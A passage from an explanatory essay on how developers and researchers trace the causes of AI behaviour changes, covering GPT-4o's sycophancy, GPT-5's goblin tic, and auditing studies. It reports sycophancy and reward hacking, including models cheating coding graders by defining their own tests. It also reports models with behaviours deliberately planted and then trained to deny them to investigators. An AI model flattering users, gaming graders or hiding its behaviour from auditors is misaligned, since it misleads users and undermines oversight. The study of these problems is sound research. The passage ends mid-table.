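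Memory was a plausible cause, because it puts information about the user into the prompt. Users could have tested this by asking the same questions with the feature switched off. The system prompt was another possible cause, and Sunday night's fix, which changed it, could easily have misled an outsider. A drop in flattery after the change wouldn't show that the old prompt was the cause, because a prompt can suppress a habit that came from training, just as a few added words reduced GPT-3's violent stories about Muslims. The rollback is better evidence, since it replaced the updated model, but it can't show which part of the update was responsible.

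### What OpenAI disclosed

Each major update of GPT-4o involved new post-training. OpenAI used several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. It often tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them in one model.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", so the published list is incomplete. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

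A simple model shows how this could happen. Let the total reward for an answer y be

R(y) = (1 − w) r(primary, y) + w r(thumbs, y),

where w is the weight of the thumbs signal. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores 1.5 points higher on thumbs. The frank answer's lead is then (1 − w) − 1.5w = 1 − 2.5w. With w below 0.4, training still favours frankness. Above 0.4 it favours flattery, even though the primary signal itself hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its weights.

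The same arithmetic explains how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. If three changes each take 0.4 off a lead of 1, any one alone leaves a lead of 0.6 and would not make the model favour flattery, but all three together bring the lead to −0.2 and would. Removing any one of the three would restore a lead of 0.2, so any of them could be called the cause.

OpenAI is much firmer about some parts of its explanation than others:

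| Part of the explanation | How firmly OpenAI states it |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | As a fact |
| The update added a reward signal based on thumbs ratings | As a fact |
| Changes that had looked beneficial separately tipped the balance together | An "early assessment" that each "may have played a part" |
| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | "We believe" |
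| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely", because it can sometimes favour agreeable answers |
| Memory made sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, and neither gives a measured rate of sycophancy for either version. The explanation based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is plausible, since people often like being agreed with and reinforcement learning can amplify a slight preference. But OpenAI's published evidence for it is mostly that the signal was new and could push the model towards sycophancy. The same holds to some extent for the other changes.

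The two accounts also leave it unclear how OpenAI used thumbs ratings before this update. In the short one, OpenAI lists the ratings among the ways it teaches its models, while in the fuller one it describes the reward signal based on them as an addition in this update. OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time OpenAI had used them this way, because it had collected them for years.

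OpenAI's tests before release do little to identify the cause. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its other behavioural evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval could score well by flattering people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched the model.

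### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Many researchers attribute sycophancy in general to preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models with public checkpoints. Their training data is public too, except that Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is not.

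The test used three benchmarks. SycEval starts with a mathematical or medical question and pushes the model towards a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is the share of these attempts that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. In the opinion benchmark, a user describes their background and beliefs before asking which of two positions the model supports. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree with the user about 50 per cent of the time. ELEPHANT measures whether advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. Language models judged the answers on all three benchmarks.

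| Benchmark and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
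| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92 per cent of the preference-trained model's score. Of the nine comparisons, preference training raised the score in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. This is good evidence that preference training was not the main source of these models' sycophancy.

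But the 92 per cent figure understates the contribution of preference training in some cases. On the opinion benchmark, Tülu 3 scored 84.8 per cent before preference training and 92.0 per cent after it. These scores are 34.8 and 42.0 points above the neutral score of 50, and the first distance is 83 per cent of the second. Preference training also supplied 7.2 of the 21.4 points that Tülu 3 gained between the base and final models, about a third.

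Averages do not show every effect of preference training. One part of ELEPHANT uses posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's answers that validated the writer from 74.0 to 87.6 per cent, but lowered it in the other two models. The rise resembles what people disliked in GPT-4o, although the same training also made OLMo 3 less likely to accept the writer's framing.

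The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during its final round of reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues could not examine the answers behind this rise because the developers release the prompts and rewards for that stage but not the model's answers.

#### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

To find out which data might teach sycophancy, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that goes with agreeing with the user. They took 450 opinion questions and recorded the activity at the answer letter, once for the letter that agreed with the user and once for the other. The average difference between the two gave the direction v. They then scored a piece of training text x as

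s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v,

where a(x) is the model's average activity on the text, μ is the average over the sampled training data, and v has length 1. A positive score means that the text activates the direction more than average.

SFT and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3 (0.025). Preference data scored higher in OLMo 3 (0.066 against 0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (0.001 against 0.014). But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during SFT, but acknowledge that the scores do not establish causation.

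The scores may not measure sycophancy well. The three highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 and for Tülu 3 consist of mathematics problems or code. In one typical example, a farmer named Mr Johnson wants to check a claim about the weight of his cows. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring texts often contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly reflect tone or subject.

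Adding the direction to a model's activity raised a judge's sycophancy score on 20 open-ended prompts from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3 the score barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2. These results show that the direction can influence answers, but they don't show that a dataset which activates it makes a model sycophantic.

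Comparing average scores also overlooks how preference training works. DPO, which OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 used, trains a model to increase

log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

relative to its starting point. If both answers flatter the user equally, the pair gives little reason to flatter more or less, however high both score. What matters is the difference between them, and preferred answers scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three models. If the direction does measure sycophancy, this supports the usual suspicion about preferences, at least as a small push. The benchmark results suggest that the push often had little effect or that something else in the training outweighed it.

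Yang and colleagues did not directly test this by removing the highest-scoring datasets and training the model again. They also note that commercial models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had been through preference training. As with "delve", an open model may have copied a habit during SFT that another company's model learned from human preferences.

### Why the stage studies disagree

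Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They gave each model a short moral account, such as one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then added a reply from the user. Their main measure of yielding was

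S = P(reversal after an opposing opinion) − P(reversal after a neutral remark),

averaged over the questions and the two verdicts. The neutral remark matters because models often reverse a verdict without any pressure.

Huang and Cai agree with Yang and colleagues that much of the overall level is present before preference training. In OLMo 3, S jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of a late phase of pretraining, when the developers introduced data containing instructions. In Apertus, a Swiss open model, S stayed low until SFT, which raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base to final model was 0.11, with S rising in some and falling in others. OLMo 3's base model had already been trained on the kind of data that SFT uses, so it is a less clean starting point than it seems.

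Later training matters much more for which questions make a model yield. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of yielding predicted the released model's pattern, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no added information, OLMo 3's base model scored at most 0.15. For the Instruct version of OLMo 3, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. For the reasoning version, the SFT checkpoint already scored 0.89, and DPO added only 0.02. So preference training can change which prompts make a model yield while leaving the average almost unchanged.

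Results from one stand-in model may also not hold for another, even a closely related one. Two released models built on the same Llama 3.1 base reacted very differently to the peanut story. An opposing opinion raised the probability of a reversal from 0.12 to 0.94 in one and from 0.49 to 0.60 in the other.

A third study seems to contradict the other two about base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then objected to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base. Tülu 3 gave up correct answers most often after SFT and less often after DPO, while OLMo 2 did so more often after each stage.

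Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models abandoned correct answers in 59 to 78 per cent of attempts. Much of the difference probably arises because SycEval's objections always name an alternative answer. When Yao and colleagues named one too, the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half the questions, not far from the 59.0 per cent that Yang and colleagues found for the same model. Half of SycEval's attempts also put the wrong answer before the question, so the prompt contained no earlier answer for the model to keep. Where the challenge came afterwards, the base models' prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which strongly encourages a new answer.

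The disagreement with Huang and Cai is harder to resolve, since they also used bare challenges and found that models in most lineages yielded before post-training. A model may be less likely to abandon its own correct answer than a moral verdict that researchers wrote for it. The studies also covered different base models, and Yao and colleagues had to exclude the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

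Yao and colleagues identify a further problem with counting changed answers. Let the gap be the model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one,

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer),

and let the push be how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Post-training made the typical lead over the runner-up between two and twenty times larger. A newer model could therefore change its answer less often just because it starts out more certain, while giving the user's opinion as much weight as before.

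### The level of sycophancy and the jump in April

The open-model studies examine how a model came to be as sycophantic as it is. OpenAI was explaining why one version was more sycophantic than the previous one, and that increase can have a different cause.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model scores 45 on a sycophancy test and SFT raises the score to 75. In the old version, reinforcement learning then lowers it to 65. The new version uses the same base model and the same SFT, but a different mix of rewards raises the score to 85. The SFT checkpoint already has 88 per cent of the new version's score, but the whole 20-point difference between the versions comes from the rewards, because the base model and SFT are the same in both.

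So preference training could contribute little to the level of sycophancy in most models and still account for the jump in GPT-4o. OpenAI's explanation assumes that the primary reward signal had been limiting existing sycophancy, which could have come from pretraining and SFT. The four cases in which preference training lowered the scores of open models are consistent with this. However, the stages before reinforcement learning may also have contributed to the jump in GPT-4o, because the April update included fresher data and OpenAI did not specify which stage of training used it.

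None of the three open-model studies compared two reward mixes that differed only in a thumbs signal, so their results don't test OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI's accounts contain no scores for GPT-4o's base model or SFT checkpoint, so they can't be used to test the open-model findings. A researcher could test the explanation by training two copies of one SFT checkpoint, one with the thumbs signal and one without it, and comparing them. To test the claim that the changes acted in combination, they would also have to add and remove the other changes.

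Only OpenAI has the thumbs ratings. The closest public substitute that Yang and colleagues examined was a set of paired Reddit replies in which users' votes favoured one reply. The favoured reply scored higher on the sycophancy direction in 52.0 to 52.6 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. But anyone reading the thread could vote, and other readers have less reason to reward flattery than the person being flattered.

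## Goblins in GPT-5 models: what the developer could check and outsiders could not

A year after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI explained another unwanted habit, this time describing much more of its internal evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models had increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces the habit to the training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose.

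### What users saw and guessed

Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". A product manager counted more than 20 unprompted mentions of goblins, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Several users guessed that "goblin" was the model's way of describing itself.

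The habit became widely known through OpenAI's attempt to stop it. In late April 2026, days after the release of GPT-5.5, users noticed an instruction in the public files of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It barred the model from talking about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, reasoned that OpenAI usually keeps Codex's prompt as short as possible, so without the line the model would probably mention goblins a lot (reproduced in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*). He was right about the behaviour, but the instruction did not reveal what caused it.

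More user complaints would not have helped much. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of such habits, points out that nobody knows how many ordinary answers there were for each odd one that users reported. It adds that such reports cannot isolate a training mechanism.

### The investigation

After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a much bigger increase. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports a rise of 3,881 per cent for the Nerdy personality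 compared with GPT-5.2, or nearly 40 times as many mentions.

OpenAI then investigated again. Most of the steps needed data that only the company had.

| Step | Private data | Nearest check from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the increase | Word counts across ChatGPT's traffic | Send the same questions to both versions |
| Find where it is concentrated | Traffic by personality setting | Send the same questions under each setting |
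| Compare answers to the same training task | Outputs saved during reinforcement learning | None |
| Find which reward favours the words | Scores from each reward signal | None |
| Test whether the habit spreads | Mention rates over training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | Compare released versions only |
| Look for reused answers | GPT-5.5's SFT data | None |

#### Where the goblins were

Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response, compared with all the other settings together, was therefore

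(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) = 26.7/0.342 ≈ 78

times as high. OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a broad internet trend, which it would have expected to show up more evenly. Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this reasonable but not enough, because internet culture may have supplied the vocabulary. The objection is fair. A model could pick up a fashionable word from its training text and use it mainly when asked to be playful.

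The figure of 78 links the behaviour to the Nerdy setting, but several causes could explain it. Nerdy's system prompt called the model "unapologetically nerdy" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. That prompt alone might lead a model to mention goblins, even if nobody had rewarded it for doing so. People who choose Nerdy may also ask more often about fantasy games, and OpenAI does not specify whether it excluded conversations in which the user had brought up goblins. Sending identical questions under every setting would rule out differences in users' interests, but would not separate the effect of the prompt from that of training.

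OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in mid-March, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If former Nerdy users had then seen goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66 per cent. The drop confirms that the setting mattered in the released model, but it would have happened whether the model had learned to mention goblins often from a reward or from ordinary text.

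#### What the reward favoured

The next comparison was the decisive one. Using Codex, OpenAI took outputs saved during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. It then checked how each reward signal had scored them. For a given dataset of tasks, the uplift is

uplift = average reward with a creature word − average reward without one.

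The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. Its uplift was positive in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

This is much better evidence of a cause than the traffic figures, because training on such a reward would tend to make the creature words more common. Comparing answers to the same task also rules out users' interests as an explanation. OpenAI could look up the scores used in its own training, whereas outsiders in the "delve" studies had to recruit people to imitate OpenAI's raters.

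OpenAI does not disclose the number of datasets or the size of the uplift. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2 per cent is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the reward had no bias for or against the words, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more would show a positive uplift about 1.3 per cent of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to arise by chance. OpenAI picked this reward out of several because it stood out, which makes a fluke easier to find, but the traffic data had already pointed to Nerdy. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. The missing size of the uplift is a more serious gap, because without it nobody can estimate how many goblins the reward should have produced.

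It is also unclear whether the reward favoured the creatures themselves or may have favoured playfulness in general, since answers with goblins were probably more playful. Either would make goblins more common, but the two call for different remedies. If the reward favoured playfulness, removing goblins from the training data might only lead the model to use another whimsical word. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in a finished answer and scoring it again, much as Peng and colleagues did when they reordered "not X, but Y".

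#### How the habit could spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared under other settings. To test whether the behaviour was spreading beyond the prompt, OpenAI tracked mentions over training in samples with and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A token's probability grows exponentially with its score, so adding δ to a rare word's score in every context makes the word about exp(δ) times as common. An increase of 1 would make it about 2.7 times as common, which is close to the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1.

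Equal relative growth also leaves the ratio between the two rates unchanged, so the reward can't have made goblins much more concentrated in Nerdy answers during the training that OpenAI tracked. The prompt or some earlier training must already have created most of any gap between the rates. The growth outside Nerdy is evidence that the reward affected the whole model, but a different reward that also favoured playful answers could have caused that growth. OpenAI's comparison of reward signals makes this less likely, but OpenAI does not report how the other signals scored.

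OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop across training stages. The Nerdy reward favours playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often during training. OpenAI then reuses some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the habit again, possibly without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. This shows that the data could have taught the model the habit. To show that the loop had run, OpenAI would also need to trace those examples to answers from Nerdy training, which it does not report doing.

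### Goblins in small open models

Outsiders can test part of this account by giving an open model the same habit. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, had a small model answer 10,000 ordinary requests as a nerdy mentor who must always include a goblin. They kept the answers that did so and fine-tuned models on them, each time with a different system prompt in front of the requests. They measured how far the habit stayed with its training prompt as

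narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the narrowness was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit appeared mostly under that prompt. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of answers under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under others.

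Zhao and colleagues think the difference depends on how closely the training prompt resembles the model's default persona, the character it adopts without instructions. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity under every prompt and measured how far it was from the activity with no added prompt. Across four habits and 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to be narrower when this distance was greater, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3 and 0.59 in Llama.

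Earlier training also strongly affected how often models mentioned goblins outside the prompt used in later training. In one experiment, models that had learned to mention goblins only through training with one system prompt did so in 0.4 per cent of answers given without that prompt. Other models were first trained to mention goblins with no system prompt, and did so in 46.4 per cent of such answers. This rose to 68.0 per cent after they received the same training as the first group. All three figures are averages over three training prompts.

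These results make direct spread from a Nerdy prompt look less automatic than OpenAI's account might suggest. They fit better with a model that already used the word "goblin" by default, perhaps because earlier supervised fine-tuning data contained it. But Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on answers that all contained a goblin, which is a much cruder training signal than a reward that tends to favour goblins.

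Their one experiment with reinforcement learning tested cheating on programming tasks. The model could define its own test function, and the grader gave full marks if that function ran without an error. After training under a prompt for an expert programmer, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt with instructions not to cheat. So a rewarded habit can spread well beyond its training prompt, even to a prompt against it. It remains untested whether a goblin habit rewarded only under the Nerdy prompt would spread as far.

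### What the account leaves open

OpenAI does not explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured creatures. Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, says the company "(kind of)" explained the habit. NDTV Profit's *Ghost In The Code* suggests a link to the fantasy fiction and role-playing games that people associate with nerds, which is plausible but is a journalist's guess. OpenAI does not describe how the reward worked, so an outsider can't tell whether the preference came from human ratings, a model that graded the answers, or written criteria.

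OpenAI also concedes that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and some users recalled goblins from as early as April 2025. If those goblins came before the Nerdy training, the reward can't have created the habit, although it could still have made it much stronger. A few early sightings would not contradict the rest of the account, since any model trained on broad text will sometimes write "goblin".

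As in its sycophancy account, OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the suspected reward, which is the main gap in its evidence. It also published summary figures rather than the underlying data, so outsiders cannot repeat the audit or look for a different reward that fits as well. The evidence is still stronger than in the sycophancy account, because OpenAI measured which answers the suspected reward had favoured.

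#### The rise in GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left Nerdy answers out of the comparison. The Nerdy prompt was therefore not necessary to trigger the habit. The result also supports OpenAI's account that the habit had spread into the model's general behaviour.

Outsiders cannot tell from the increase which part of training caused it. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and does not say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. The model could have learned the habit directly from the reward, from reused answers in its SFT data, or from both. It could also behave the same way if creature words had entered the SFT data from somewhere else.

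Outsiders can test one of the remedies. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction about creatures, so anyone can give GPT-5.5 the same tasks with and without the instruction and count mentions of goblins to see how well it suppresses them. The changes to training are harder to assess, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data together. If a later model stops mentioning goblins, its behaviour alone won't show which change was responsible.

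## Experiments in which the researchers control the cause

Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time, which OpenAI did not do when it tried to get rid of the goblins. They also know what they changed, so they can check whether a method for explaining changes in behaviour identifies the right cause.

### Finding planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated investigator could find a behaviour deliberately trained into a model. The researchers trained each of several copies of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented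 documents about a model that had it. The researchers then used one of two kinds of further training to teach each copy not to admit the behaviour. The combinations made four models per behaviour and 56 in all.

The investigator, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best method raised this to 58.0 per cent without access to the model's internals. In this method, a helper model wrote many fragments of text, the target continued them outside the usual chat format, and the investigator read the results. When the investigator had to write the fragments itself, it did not use the tool in two thirds of runs and did no better than with chat. An outsider may be unable to use this method on a commercial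 model, because a chat interface like the one that hindered the chess experiments does not continue raw text.

Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped on only some models. Among models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Among models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. In one case, a sparse autoencoder raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two of the outside methods detected it in 15.

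Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. The average success rate across all the tools ranged from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In that hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. People outside a company don't know which kind of training produced a commercial model's behaviour, so they can't tell which of these rates would apply to it.

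To succeed in AuditBench, an investigator only had to name the behaviour. The four models that share a behaviour have different training histories, but the same guess is correct for all four. Some clues about training did come up. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator made a model with this behaviour write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator used this to find the trigger, but AuditBench does not measure whether it could also have worked out what the training conversations contained.

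### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

After finding a behaviour, researchers can look for the feature of the prompt that triggers it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a procedure that automates this search. It collects 30 answers to each of many real user prompts, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviours. An investigating model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

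In one experiment, Google's open model Gemma 3 explained a short program containing a function with two parameters named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 answers. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. The names had caused the mistake. Why training left Gemma so dependent on names is a separate question, and Karvonen and colleagues explicitly exclude training data from their definition of an explanation.

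The procedure needs only the model's answers and costs one or two dollars per behaviour, so outsiders could use it on a closed model. It also provided a test of tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs it could also query one of three tools that translate internal activity into words or labelled features. Karvonen and colleagues scored its estimates by

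AUROC = P(a true claim receives a higher estimate than a false one),

where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. Opus did just as well by reading the conversation.

The tools usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour without linking them. One tool's descriptions stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the claims in which it actually did so.

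This result should lower confidence in explanations that rest on reading a model's activity, but it has less bearing on experiments that alter the activity. The rules forbade Opus to intervene, since an intervention comes close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict, whereas the steering of Llama and the dampening of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both interventions. The behaviours were also mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. In a summary for Anthropic, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as suggestive evidence. They add that most case studies in system cards do not compare the tool with simply reading the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tool contributed.

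Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that people need internal tools to think of possible causes. An earlier study had used such a tool to explain why a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The cause was fine-tuning data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Opus 4.1 included the right one in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. Three other published cases gave similar results. Four cases are not many, but they fit the history of "delve", where outsiders could easily list possible causes but struggled to choose between them.

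### Agents that compare two models

Google DeepMind built an agent that looks directly at changes from one version to the next, which neither of the previous experiments does. It sends the same prompts to two models for at most ten rounds, sampling each answer up to five times. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. Because it can choose its own prompts, it can find differences that a fixed set of questions would miss.

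It reported many specific differences between pairs of Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis helplines when it refused requests about violence, even if nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro did not. Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly named the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names.

It is less clear how often such claims are correct. Google DeepMind says that the findings passed spot checks, which is encouraging but isn't a measured success rate. It also had the agent compare a model with itself, and calls the rate of false findings low. In other tests, the researchers gave one model a hidden instruction that applied only when the prompt met some condition. The agent was generally better at identifying the change in behaviour than the condition that triggered it. For example, one model switched its style of indenting code only when a prompt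 mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the new style but reported it as if it applied to all code.

The agent can also report true differences and miss the important one. Other researchers had trained a version of Gemma 2 to assume that its user was a woman. The agent never found this, but reported that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to point out that it was an AI. Several of these differences seemed real when the researchers checked them, so training aimed at one habit had evidently changed others. An outsider who noticed the shorter answers might have mistakenly looked for training on length.

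### Asking the model

A user who wants to know why a model has changed may ask it. Models have some knowledge of their trained behaviours, as Betley and colleagues argued in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted the planted behaviour when asked directly, but did so much less often after being trained not to confess, even though the behaviours remained. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent.

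Admissions can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The investigator wasted time on these, and its success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. Models trained on documents confessed more readily than those trained on conversations, and they may have been repeating what the documents said about them. A commercial model trained on news articles about ChatGPT's flattery might likewise call itself a flatterer even if it was not one.

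*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) measures how reliable such reports are. The researchers asked Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, about conversations in which it might have flattered a user, lied under pressure, cheated on a programming task or falsely claimed to have run code. Its direct answers separated misconduct from good conduct with an average AUROC of 0.776. A different model that only read the transcripts did better, at 0.828. The researchers then trained Qwen to answer questions about itself in a separate role and in the third person, using questions whose answers they could check against its behaviour. This raised its score to 0.907.

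Studies disagree about whether a model has inside information about itself. If it does, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data about it. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, both with about 8 billion weights, on data about themselves and about each other, and found no advantage for self-prediction. The introspection study found a large advantage, since two other models trained on the data about Qwen3.6 scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But an outside model scored 0.828 without any such training, so the training may have worked badly on those two models. If so, the comparison exaggerates the value of inside information. A real advantage that appears only in larger models would also fit both studies' results.

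All these questions concern what a model did or would do, not which part of its training was responsible. There is little reason to expect a model to identify that part correctly, because training examples don't come with a record of why the developer chose them or what would have happened without them.

### Missing knowledge or suppressed knowledge

A model that gives no information about a politician may lack the information or may have learned to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created both situations for a different subject, biological threats, so the cause was known in each case. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full collection of text. For the others, they first removed text related to biological threats, using a list of keywords and, in one version, a classifier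 that rechecked part of what the list had flagged. The stricter filter removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. For comparison, they used post-training to disrupt the unfiltered model's internal activity whenever the subject came up.

Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of what the models knew. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and in a separate test they had the models judge each answer without seeing the others.

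Filtering and suppression had similar effects on answers to direct questions, but other tests distinguished them. Both kinds of model did much worse than the unfiltered one on direct questions about the subject, and their general knowledge was almost unaffected.

| Test | Filtered model | Model with suppressed knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Little knowledge | Little knowledge |
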